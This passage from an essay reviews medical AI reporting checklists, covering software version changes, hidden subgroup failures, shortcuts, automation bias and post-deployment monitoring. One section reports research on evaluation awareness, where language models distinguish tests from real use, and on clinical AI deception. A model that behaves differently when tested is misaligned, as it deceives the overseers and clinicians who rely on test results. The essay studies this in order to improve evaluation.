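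Studies covered by STARD-AI often run a finished system on stored cases, so their reports mainly need to identify the system. STARD 2015 already required authors to describe a test in enough detail for others to repeat it, which for software should include the version. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide for dental imaging researchers, outlines what STARD-AI emphasises beyond the older checklist: the origin and preparation of the data, the development of the algorithm, external evaluation, fairness and transparency. The outline does not mention versions or updates.

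DECIDE-AI has the most demanding requirement. Item 4a covers the version used at the start of the study. Under item 11, authors must report any change to the system or its hardware during the study, with the date, the reason and "any changes in outcomes observed after each of them". Vasey and colleagues define the system as the algorithm and its supporting software and hardware, so a new display program would count as a change even if the model stayed the same.

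### The argument over changing a system during a study

The DECIDE-AI experts disagreed about whether to modify a system during a study. Vasey and colleagues report that in a comparative trial, such as a randomised one, changes are questionable unless the protocol provides for them. Some researchers consider them impermissible because they can make the results impossible to interpret.

Early studies, by contrast, seldom aim to settle whether a system works, so a team that sees nurses ignoring an alarm because it appears on the wrong screen has good reason to move it. Vasey and colleagues argue that repeated cycles of design and evaluation, if safe and openly reported, let developers fit the system to its users. The large trial can then test an improved version that no longer changes. Item 11 therefore permits changes but requires authors to account for them.

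The guideline for small studies requires more detail about the effect of an update than the guideline for large trials. CONSORT-AI's explanation covers what changed and why, but not whether patients' results differed afterwards. CONSORT-AI may have assumed that trial software would rarely change. When it does change, though, the missing detail matters more in a randomised trial, because hospitals are more likely to act on the results.

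### Two versions behind one number

Suppose a trial tests software on 200 patients with a disease. The version used for the first 100 detects 80% of cases. The manufacturer then releases an update, and the version used for the other 100 detects 90%.

| | Patients with the disease | Cases detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Second version | 100 | 90 | 90% |
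| Reported together | 200 | 170 | 85% |

Neither version has a sensitivity of 85%. A hospital that buys the software after the trial will get the second version, so the published figure is too low. If the update had made the software worse, the figure would be too high. The figure also depends on when the update arrived. With 150 patients on the first version and 50 on the second, it would have been 82.5%.

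The combined figure also looks more trustworthy because its margin of error is about 5 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the first version and 6 for the second. Authors who want a precise result have some incentive to pool the two versions' results.

Separate results for each version of a model can be hard to compare, because patients who arrived after the update may differ from those who came before. A randomised trial can reduce this problem by comparing the patients on each version with control patients who joined during the same months.

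Researchers can also rerun the old cases on the new software. *Training the diagnostic artificial intelligence in thyroid sonography* describes a study that compared software with a human assessor in grading lumps in the thyroid gland. After a major software update, the researchers reanalysed the saved scans of the first 110 patients so that all 133 had results from the same version. The updated software graded 210 of 227 lumps (92.6%) correctly by the assessor's standard.

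But the manufacturer had trained the update partly on what the study calls "the Mainz data", apparently from the researchers' own clinic. If those data included the first 110 patients, the software was partly tested on cases it had been trained on. The 23 patients who joined later are a cleaner test. The software agreed with the assessor on 32 of their 33 lumps, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. A report that followed CONSORT-AI's explanation of item 5 (i) would disclose the update, but the explanation does not specifically mention whether the study's own patients helped to train it.

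### Why CONSORT-AI left out continuously learning systems

The experts at the Birmingham meeting discussed continuously learning systems at length but left them out of CONSORT-AI because of a lack of tangible examples in healthcare. Liu and colleagues promised to monitor the topic and revisit it in future versions of the guideline.

In the same passage, they warn that small software changes, whether continuous or occasional, intended or not, could seriously affect safety after deployment. They call it vital to document these changes by version number and to have a robust plan for surveillance after release.

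A lack of examples is a reasonable objection to adding an item to a list of minimum requirements, because experts who have never seen a trial of a learning system would have to guess what readers need. But the same team wrote SPIRIT-AI despite a lack of examples, and the case for acting early is at least as strong for systems that change without anyone deciding to change them.

Item 5 (i) would be an awkward fit for a system that keeps learning. Its explanation requires authors to describe what changed between versions, and a system that retrains every night might go through several hundred versions in a year. Readers would learn more from the rules for retraining: which patients' data the system uses, how often it retrains, who checks the result before doctors see it, and whether staff can restore an earlier version. DECIDE-AI suits such systems a little better. Vasey and colleagues list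 continuous learning among the changes that an early study has to account for, and they define a version as the system's state at a single point in time, so a team could save a copy each month and report on those copies.

No revised CONSORT-AI seems to have appeared as of December 2026, almost seven years after the meeting, so the advice in the *CONSORT 2025 statement* to keep using the existing version still stands. The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs*, which covers designs other than trials, lists AI projects on mental health and endoscopy but none on continuously learning systems.

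### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Regulators have meanwhile developed a way to let a product change within set limits after it is authorised. In the United States, a manufacturer traditionally had to make a new submission to the FDA for each significant modification. It can now include a predetermined change control plan when it first applies to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), the agency issued guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024 and the current version on 18 August 2025.

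The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, adds that the testing protocol must set in advance the criteria for accepting a change. For example, a company might plan to retrain its software on scans from more hospitals and release the result only if sensitivity on a fixed set of test cases stays within an agreed limit.

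A proposed reform would also add change control plans to EU device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that updating a model in the EU can trigger a new conformity assessment, the check a device must pass before sale, and that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell models that do not change. The EU's AI Act already exempts changes that the manufacturer defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

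These rules partly justify the 2020 decision. If regulators make it hard to change a device, manufacturers will sell few that learn continuously, and trials of them will stay rare. But planned updates are now a normal legal way to change a device, and neither CONSORT-AI nor DECIDE-AI requires authors to state whether a device has an update plan. With one sentence on this, a hospital would know which parts of the software may differ by the time it buys the product.

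### How often devices change, and by how much

Manufacturers have been slow to use the plans. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found them in the public summaries of 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The share has probably risen since, because the guidance came out only in December of that year.

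Counts of actual updates are older. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data. That figure will miss changes too small to need a submission. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) found that most updates on record added functions or marketing claims, so they were closer to new products than to improved models. Among the rest, 21 devices had changes to the input they accept, 13 to the model's design and five to the intended patients. For another 22, the public record lists a change to the model without specifying it, so a researcher relying on that record could not give the description of changes that CONSORT-AI's explanation requires.

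*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of two versions of a model. The team, which includes staff of the manufacturer, Imvaria, tested Fibresolve, software that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This disease is a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The first version of the software used only CT scans. The second, which Imvaria developed under a change control plan, also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The team ran both versions on data from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

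| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |

The new version was right about three more patients with the disease and three more without it, and the two versions agreed on 96.7% of patients. The team acknowledges that a difference this small could easily be chance. The study aimed to show that the update had not made the software worse by 10 percentage points or more, a margin set in the plan, and it succeeded.

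That margin is generous for software that finds only 41% of cases. In principle, an update that lowered sensitivity to 35% could also pass if the test included enough patients. But under the framework, manufacturers compare each change with the version the FDA originally authorised, which stops small permitted losses from adding up over several updates. Reusing the same 300 patients for each test would create another risk, because developers could gradually fit the software to them.

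The version number alone would also mislead readers slightly. The second version uses the first version's model when a patient's lung capacity is missing, so 29 of the 300 patients got predictions from the old model.

Other updates change performance more. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* found that version 7 of a program for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays significantly outperformed version 6 in South Africa and Lesotho. The two versions needed different cut-off scores, so a clinic that installs version 7 but keeps its old cut-off may send the wrong number of people for further tests.

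It can be hard to tell from performance alone whether software has changed. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports two audits of a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. Sensitivity rose from 84.6% to 90.9%, and the researchers suggest that the program may have adapted to feedback. But the audits covered only 59 and 46 scans, of which 13 and 6 went unprocessed, so chance could explain the rise. Recording the version at each audit would at least show whether the manufacturer had released an update in between.

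### Should a trial freeze the software?

The argument for freezing the model during a trial is that the result has to apply to a particular product. If the software changes halfway through, each version is tested on fewer patients and the trial may be too small to judge either. A developer who updates the system after seeing results might also tune it to the trial's patients. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes testing in which the developer updated the software both when results were unsatisfactory and during testing to improve performance. The team ran a new accuracy test after changes to the model's design but considered one redundant after corrections to the code. Skipping the test saves work, but correcting the way a program reads its input can change its output as much as retraining.

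The argument against freezing the model is that the tested version may have been replaced by the time the paper appears. Epic replaced its sepsis alarm about a year after the University of Michigan published its test of the original. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) write in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* that companies regularly release new versions of tuberculosis software and advertise small gains. Theirs was the first independent comparison of the versions of Lunit's program, which the World Health Organization recommends, and it used X-rays from a screening project in Ho Chi Minh City. Companies that host language models can replace a model without telling its users. A frozen model may also perform worse as the trial goes on, because patients and medical practice change.

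Freezing the software is still the better default for a randomised trial. Researchers can later compare the frozen version with its successor by running both on the same stored cases, as the Fibresolve team did, which costs far less than another trial. If a trial mixes versions without recording which one was used for each patient, they cannot easily separate the results. Evidence from the frozen version carries over best when the two versions agree on nearly all patients. If the new version flags different people or presents its output differently, doctors may respond differently, and researchers cannot learn that from stored scans. A small live study of the kind DECIDE-AI covers would then be a sensible next step.

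Freezing the model does not work for a continuously learning system, because it removes the feature that the trial is meant to test. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a review of guidance and evidence from 2017 to 2025, describes adaptive trials as an alternative. In these trials, researchers analyse interim results, retrain the algorithm and validate it again before continuing. According to the review, an update could endanger patients if it reaches them before anyone has validated it.

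Either design would be easier to judge if a revised item 5 (i) required trials to report the dates of each version, the number of patients it was used for, their results, and whether any trial data were used to develop the next version. Most trials would need only one line, because they would have used only one version.

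## What the checklists ask about failures that look like success

A trial can give readers a false picture of how well a system works even if it tests a single version and names it correctly. Failures that look like success come in three kinds, with different causes.

A system can perform well on average and still fail for a particular group of patients. This often happens when a model has learned a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the disease in the data without being part of it, such as the hospital that took the scan. Misplaced reliance occurs when a clinician accepts a wrong answer from the system, perhaps because it reads fluently or because the system's recent answers were right. Test-dependent behaviour occurs when a model responds differently to input that resembles a test, so its test results do not predict what it will do in use.

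### What counts as an error

CONSORT-AI item 19 requires authors to describe the results of any analysis of performance errors and how they identified the errors, or to explain why they did no such analysis. SPIRIT-AI item 22 sets the same requirement for plans in the protocol, so a reader with both documents can check whether the team did the analysis it planned.

Liu and colleagues define a performance error as any case in which the system "fails to perform as expected", which can mean a small drop in accuracy, a wrong prediction or no output at all. They leave researchers to decide which failures count, preferably based on earlier evidence. Some freedom makes sense, because a system that adjusts a drug infusion fails in different ways from one that reads scans. But researchers will not count a type of failure they have not thought of.

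The experts who wrote the item were worried about errors that people cannot easily detect or explain. For example, a change to a medical image that is invisible to the human eye can completely alter a system's diagnosis. Cruz Rivera and colleagues report that the group added two protocol items in response, item 22 and the one on earlier evidence for the system. Neither requires a method that can find such errors. A trial team that counts only the errors doctors reported will miss any the doctors could not detect, yet it will still comply with item 19. Readers get some protection because the team must say how it identified errors, so they can tell that a count based on doctors' reports is a minimum.

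DECIDE-AI is more thorough. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reprints its full checklist. Authors must define significant errors and say how they identified them (item 6a), then give their rate, apparent causes and potential effect on patients (item 13a). These errors include user mistakes as well as software and hardware faults. Authors must also report any harm they observed, including indirect harm (item 13b), and discuss what the results indicate about safety (item 16).

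Authors can complete all these items honestly and still miss a failure that looks like success, because the items mostly cover what the study looked for. The table lists the closest items for each failure and the extra work that would reveal it.

| Failure | Closest items | What the authors would have to do to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor results for a group that the data identify | TRIPOD+AI 23a | Compare results between groups |
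| Poor results for a group that nobody recorded | CONSORT-AI 19, DECIDE-AI 13a | Look for a pattern in the missed cases |
| Shortcut | TRIPOD+AI 16 and 23b | Test the model where the shortcut is absent |
| Wrong answer that a clinician accepts | DECIDE-AI 12 and 13a | Check accepted answers against an independent diagnosis |
| Test-dependent behaviour | None | Compare the study with routine use |

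### Averages that hide a failing group

Suppose 95% of cases of a disease are a common form and 5% are a rare form. Software detects 95% of the common cases and 30% of the rare ones. In a study of 2,000 patients with the same mix of cases, it would detect 1,805 of the 1,900 common cases and 30 of the 100 rare ones, or about 92% of all cases.

| | Patients | Detected | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
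| Common form | 1,900 | 1,805 | 95 | 95% |
| Rare form | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| All patients | 2,000 | 1,835 | 165 | 92% |

The software's overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 92%, and it would still be about 90% if the software missed every rare case. The problem is easier to see in the missed cases, because patients with the rare form make up 42% of them but only 5% of the total. An author who follows CONSORT-AI item 19 and reads through the 165 missed scans could well spot the pattern.

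Few studies are that large. With 200 patients, only about ten would have the rare form, and the software would find about three of them. The margin of error on overall sensitivity would be about 4 percentage points, so the study could not rule out a sensitivity of 95% for all patients. Three out of ten is also imprecise, but it is far below 95%, so a small subgroup can still reveal a large failure if it is analyzed separately.

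TRIPOD+AI comes closest to requiring authors to check for failures that look like success. Item 23a covers performance "including for any key subgroups", with sociodemographic groups as the example, and items 14 and 25 cover fairness. STARD-AI also has items on algorithmic bias and fairness. DECIDE-AI requires results only for subgroups the researchers chose in advance, and CONSORT-AI only encourages subgroup comparisons in its discussion section.

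Yet the example could pass all of these. If the rare form is equally common in men and women, young and old, a table by age and sex will show a sensitivity of about 92% in every row. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes this as a general problem in medical imaging. Failures tend to cluster in technical, anatomical or demographic groups, but the information developers have about each image does not always identify these groups. Similarly, *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which software for outlining skin lesions did markedly worse on dark skin, which the researchers could discover only because they assessed skin tone.

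Subgroup discovery methods can find unrecorded groups. An algorithm sorts images into sets that differ systematically, and researchers then measure performance in each set. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) tested this on synthetic and real medical images and found that it can expose performance gaps, though checking whether the discovered groups are meaningful remains hard. *meval* (2025) presents a statistical toolbox for comparing subgroups and notes that most guidance on evaluating models covers overall performance and offers little help with subgroups. These comparisons are statistically difficult because a team that compares 20 groups can expect about one to look different by chance alone.

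Average scores can also hide dangerous errors by language models. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, for which clinicians had marked the dangerous answers. The serious errors fell in a small subset of the questions, and safety did not rise in step with accuracy. An accuracy score counts harmless and dangerous mistakes equally, and authors can do the same under CONSORT-AI's definition of a performance error. DECIDE-AI's item 13a is better here because it covers the potential effect on patients.

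*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that reassuring stability scores can likewise hide the fact that a model has stopped working properly. A model that gave the same useless reply however a patient phrased a complaint, for instance, would be perfectly stable. The study also found that extra training on medical material made models less logically stable and less fair, so a label such as "medically trained" doesn't guarantee either quality.

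### A model that reads the hospital

When software relies on a shortcut, even its correct answers are misleading. The software that finds collapsed lungs by recognising the chest drain is right about every patient who has a collapsed lung and a drain, so an analysis of its errors will not include those cases.

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. At the first, 40% of the patients have pneumonia, and at the second 5% do. A model learns to tell which hospital an X-ray came from, perhaps from a mark that the machine leaves in the corner, and gives every patient at the first hospital a high score and every patient at the second a low one. It has learned nothing about lungs, but its AUROC is 0.75 because 89% of the patients with pneumonia are at the first hospital, compared with 39% of those without it. Within either hospital the AUROC is 0.5, the same as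 guessing.

Setting aside some of the 2,000 X-rays for testing would not help, because the shortcut works on those too. Separate results for each hospital would expose it, but TRIPOD+AI requires them only if the researchers examined how performance varied between hospitals. An honest team that never checked could therefore publish 0.75 and satisfy the item. Item 16 would at least let a careful reader see that all the data came from the same hospitals.

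Shortcuts are easier to spot in models with a short list of inputs. TRIPOD+AI requires authors to define every predictor, so a reader who sees the time of a blood test on the list can question why the model uses it. A model that works directly on images has no such list, so outsiders would have to test it for shortcuts themselves, which they can do only if the developer gives them access.

### Wrong answers that doctors accept

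Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. To establish trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

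| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The figures probably do not apply directly to hospitals, because the suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms and the stakes were not real.

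A lower error rate would make the effect harder to see. If 5% of the suggestions were wrong and the inexperienced radiologists behaved as they did in the experiment, they would rate 76.7% of mammograms correctly. That is only three points below their score with perfect suggestions, although the wrong suggestions would still mislead them four times out of five. A randomised trial that measured only the doctors' overall accuracy would therefore include the harm in its result but give little indication of the cause.

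*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Wrong advice from an AI system made their diagnoses less accurate than when they worked without help. Correct advice made accurate decisions ten times more likely, according to the review, though this probably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. The review also reports that doctors defer more when an answer is hard to check, and that showing them the system's reasons does not reliably help and sometimes increases their trust in wrong answers.

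Doctors can also rely too little on AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised simulation in which an AI assistant made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient. It found signs of overreliance, but it also cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

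It is less clear whether fluent writing makes matters worse. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists a rating, not confident prose, and *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect of fluent language a plausible concern that the studies it found had not tested directly. Some evidence comes from a study of a language model in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, discussed in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026). The model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the paper argues that this high average obscured rare harmful advice and that clinicians did not reliably catch it. A 99% match still means about 100 departures per 10,000 cases, though not all of them would be dangerous.

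CONSORT-AI item 5 (vi) requires authors to report departures from the protocol. But a doctor who acts on a wrong recommendation has usually followed the protocol, so there is no departure to report.

DECIDE-AI item 12, on users' agreement with the system, gets closer, but an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing when the system was right. For example, two hospitals might use a system that is wrong about 10 patients in every 100. If doctors at each hospital reject six of the 100 answers, agreement is 94% at both. At the first hospital, all six rejected answers were wrong, so if the doctors then reached the right diagnosis, four wrong decisions remain. At the second, all six were right, so there are 16 wrong decisions, because the doctors also accepted all ten wrong answers.

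An honest author may not notice when a doctor and an AI system make the same mistake. Because the two agree, nobody has a reason to file an error report, and the mistake emerges only if a biopsy, a later scan or a second reader contradicts them both. Published studies often report neither how often clinicians agreed with the system nor how often the system was wrong. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* reviewed six studies. Two assessed agreement, and none reported whether the system's recommendations contained errors. None of the 11 primary care studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reported how often clinicians agreed with the system or overrode it.

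### Models that respond differently to a test

Researchers have found signs that language models distinguish tests from ordinary use, which they call evaluation awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, recorded the internal activity of six models on real users' conversations and on standard test questions. A simple classifier could use this activity to tell the two apart in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in the network. But when another AI model checked the models' written answers for signs that they had identified a test, it found none in at least 93.9% of the answers.

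*EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models read transcripts and judge whether they came from tests. It used 13 sets of tests, and the models achieved an AUROC above 0.75. An earlier benchmark that it cites, with 1,000 transcripts and nine leading models, reported an AUROC as high as 0.83, and 0.95 for transcripts of models carrying out tasks as agents.

Both papers mainly measure whether models can tell a test from ordinary use, not whether they behave differently when tested. Developers and testers still take the possibility of different behavior seriously. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

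None of this evidence comes from medical use. Heidari and colleagues' test questions covered school mathematics, truthfulness and honesty. *Clinical LLM Deception Raises Safety Governance Concerns*, a trade-press report, notes that the clinical literature on AI deception is scarce and that nobody has data on how common it is in healthcare. So if a medical system does well in a study and badly in a clinic, that alone is not evidence of test-dependent behaviour.

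The gap between tests and real use also has more ordinary explanations. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes it to unstated assumptions, for example that patients ask one tidy question, when in practice they ramble over several messages. The format of a test can also change the answers. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) had models judge the urgency of 60 patient descriptions, varying whether the description was structured or conversational and whether the model had to choose a letter from A to D or could answer freely. The clinical text was identical, and the researchers traced apparent failures of judgement to the multiple-choice format, which made the models look worse than they were.

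An honest author who follows the current checklist items has almost no chance of noticing that a model behaves differently when tested, because all the author's data come from the study. The risk is probably greatest in studies that use exam questions or tidied-up cases, which least resemble routine care. In a randomised trial that runs the system through the hospital's normal software on normal records, the model's inputs differ little from those in routine care.

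### Whether the panels could have gone further

Most of the panels voted before anyone had documented such behaviour, and there is still no agreed way to measure it. For test-dependent behaviour, this is a convincing defence of the panels. The CONSORT-AI, DECIDE-AI and TRIPOD+AI groups had voted by July 2022. *EvalDetectBench* traces the first observation to a 2024 report on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus, which wrote during a task that an odd passage might be there to test it. STARD-AI came out in 2025, but its team had based the candidate items on evidence from early 2020.

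There is no settled way to measure evaluation awareness. When Heidari and colleagues compared the models' internal signals with what the models wrote, prompt by prompt, the correlation stayed below 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *EvalDetectBench* found that the prompts used to draw out a model's judgement need adjusting for each model, and that a fixed set underestimates the ability by up to 0.08 on the AUROC scale. If a checklist required a score for evaluation awareness, readers would not be able to compare the scores.

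The defence is much weaker for the other failures. Researchers had described automation bias in aviation and then in clinical software long before the AI panels met, and Vasey and colleagues knew enough about users' trust to debate an item on it. Liu and colleagues cite studies of AI systems that were systematically biased. The TRIPOD+AI group adopted item 23a, which covers subgroups, even though there was little statistical guidance on them.

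DECIDE-AI's item 12 could also cover misplaced reliance without a new measure, by requiring authors to report agreement separately for cases where the system was right and cases where it was wrong. When a small early study has no independent diagnosis to check against, its authors could say so. TRIPOD+AI's item 23a could require authors to state whether they looked for groups the model fails on beyond those recorded in the data.

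The main objection to adding items is length. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a 2026 review, names the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier to its use. That is a good reason to amend existing items before writing new ones. It is also a good reason to put test-dependent behaviour in the separate checklists for language models and leave it out of those for scan-reading software, since the evidence so far concerns language models. A useful item would require authors to say how the inputs in their study differed from those in routine use. They could do this without measuring evaluation awareness, and their answers would also show where tidy questions and multiple-choice formats had distorted results for unrelated reasons.

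## What the checklists ask about monitoring after deployment

New scanners, careless updates and undetected shortcuts can cause most of their harm after a study has finished, when doctors use the system every day and no research team is counting its mistakes. A hospital would need to monitor the system after deployment to notice this harm. CONSORT-AI, SPIRIT-AI, DECIDE-AI and TRIPOD+AI have no item on such monitoring, and it is not among the subjects that STARD-AI added to its parent checklist.

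### Where each guideline stops

Each guideline covers a type of study that ends before routine use begins. In the DECIDE-AI paper, Vasey and colleagues match the guidelines to stages like those of drug development. They assign none of the five guidelines to the last stage, surveillance after release.

| Guideline | Study it covers | Items closest to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Building or testing a model on data | 27a to 27c, on using the model and on further research |
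| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy | 28 and 29, on how the test data compare with the intended patients and other datasets |
| DECIDE-AI | First live use | 6, 13 and 16, on errors and harm during the study |
| SPIRIT-AI | Plan for a randomised trial | 22, on plans to analyse errors |
| CONSORT-AI | Report of a randomised trial | 19, on the analysis of errors |

The gap is oddest in CONSORT-AI, because Liu and colleagues write in their discussion that a robust surveillance plan after deployment is "of vital importance", but none of the 14 items requires authors to mention one. The remark comes at the end of the passage on continuously learning systems, which the group had decided to leave out, so the surveillance plan may have been dropped with them. But a system that never changes also needs monitoring, because its patients and equipment change.

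DECIDE-AI comes closest to asking for monitoring after deployment. A team that properly follows its items on errors and harm in effect monitors the software for the length of the study. But the checklist does not require the team to state whether anyone will continue monitoring once the study ends and the hospital keeps the software.

TRIPOD+AI goes further, with items on how users should handle poor input data (27a) and what expertise they need (27b). Item 27c covers only further research. A hospital could learn from a paper's answers to these items what to do about a missing blood test, but not when to suspect that the model has stopped working.

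Other frameworks have a similar bias towards research. López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies*, reviewed 46 documents and found that 88% targeted investigational use. They also checked the frameworks against ten ethical principles from UNESCO. The two least common were human oversight (24.4%) and adaptive governance (33.3%), probably the two closest to monitoring. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the documents include ethics checklists and literature reviews as well as reporting guidelines.

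### What monitoring involves

To monitor a system, a hospital needs confirmed outcomes (what each patient turned out to have), a performance measure calculated from them, a limit beyond which somebody must act, and a person or committee with the authority to switch the system off.

Confirmed outcomes are usually the hardest to get. If software flags a woman's screening mammogram, a biopsy may show within weeks whether it was right. No biopsy follows if the software clears her, and a missed cancer may be found a year or two later, perhaps at another hospital. Treatment can also obscure the outcome. If an early sepsis alert leads to antibiotics that work, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, so a useful alert is recorded as false.

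It is also unclear which measure to watch. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, argues that researchers no longer need to show that monitoring is desirable and should work out how to do it. Its open questions include which measures should trigger action, how to check results for subgroups when confirmed outcomes are late or scarce, and how to measure harms such as alert fatigue, where staff ignore alarms because there are too many.

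A hospital can track some measures without knowing patient outcomes, including the share of patients the software flags, their average age, and the number of missing blood results. This will catch crude faults, such as a laboratory changing its units, often within days, but it can miss a fall in accuracy completely.

The authority to act on monitoring results matters as much as the measurements. In their 2021 article on distribution shift, Finlayson and colleagues describe how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alarm in April 2020 because Covid had changed the likely causes of a fever and the alarm was producing spurious alerts. The hospital already had a committee governing clinical AI that could make this decision. Many hospitals would first have to work out whose decision it was. The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist* (2025), written for teams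 that develop or introduce AI systems, does not prescribe roles and responsibilities.

### How many patients it takes to notice a problem

Suppose software detects 90% of cancers when a hospital buys it, and the hospital wants to know if that figure drops to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real drop. The standard formula is:

cases needed = ((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8))²

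The multiplier 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.842 to the 80% chance of noticing a real drop. The hospital needs about 69 confirmed cancers, which means checking about 6,900 patients if 1% of them have cancer. The table repeats the calculation for larger and smaller drops at a hospital that uses the software on 500 patients a month.

| Sensitivity drops from 90% to | Confirmed cases needed | Patients to check | Time needed | Extra cancers missed by then |
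|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 2,000 | 4 months | 4 |
| 80% | 69 | 6,900 | 14 months | 7 |
| 85% | 253 | 25,300 | Over 4 years | 13 |

A small drop does more harm than a large one before the hospital can be reasonably sure of it.

With 69 cases, the hospital could set its limit at 12 missed cancers. The software would reach that limit about 4% of the time if it still detected 90% of cancers, and about 75% of the time if its detection rate had dropped to 80%. The 75% is slightly lower than planned because the formula is an approximation. A hospital that tests 12 unrelated systems a year, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

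The harder task is to find the missed cancers. If the software also flags 10% of healthy people, it flags about 745 of the 6,900 patients and clears the rest. About seven of the cleared patients have cancer before the drop, and about 14 after it. The hospital therefore has to notice seven extra cancers among more than 6,000 people the software cleared. Measures that are easier to collect barely change. The share of patients flagged falls from 10.8% to 10.7%, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 8.3% to 7.5%.

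Real audits can be far smaller. The two audits of the program that detects blood clots in the lungs covered 59 and 46 scans, too few to include 69 confirmed cases.

A manufacturer could pool the results of ten such hospitals and reach 69 cases in about six weeks, which would work well for detecting a faulty update that affected all ten. But if one hospital changed its scanner and sensitivity there dropped to 80% while the other nine stayed at 90%, the pooled figure would be 89%. Detecting that drop would take about 5,700 cases, or more than nine years of data from the ten hospitals. The affected hospital could detect the problem in 14 months by looking at its own patients. Manufacturers and hospitals both need to monitor because they are good at detecting different failures.

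All these calculations assume that the hospital knows the software's starting sensitivity. If a study included 69 cancers and the software found 62, the measured sensitivity would be 90%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The true sensitivity could be 83%, and a limit based on 90% would then probably set off an alarm even though nothing had changed. TRIPOD+AI requires papers to report the margin of error, which would let the hospital see this risk.

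### Who monitors, and who has to

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, states that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated. It gives no count, so the claim is better read as an informed judgement than a measurement. The claim fits the case of Epic's sepsis alarm, which hundreds of hospitals were using before the University of Michigan published its test.

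The guide also describes surveillance and recalibration as "rarely funded and even more rarely mandated". That is fair for hospitals, but less so for manufacturers, who have legal duties in the European Union and the United States. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has issued guidance on AI with CHAI.

| Rule or guidance | Who should act | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
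|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturers | A surveillance plan for every device, prompt reports of serious incidents, and regular safety reports for all but the lowest-risk devices | Binding |
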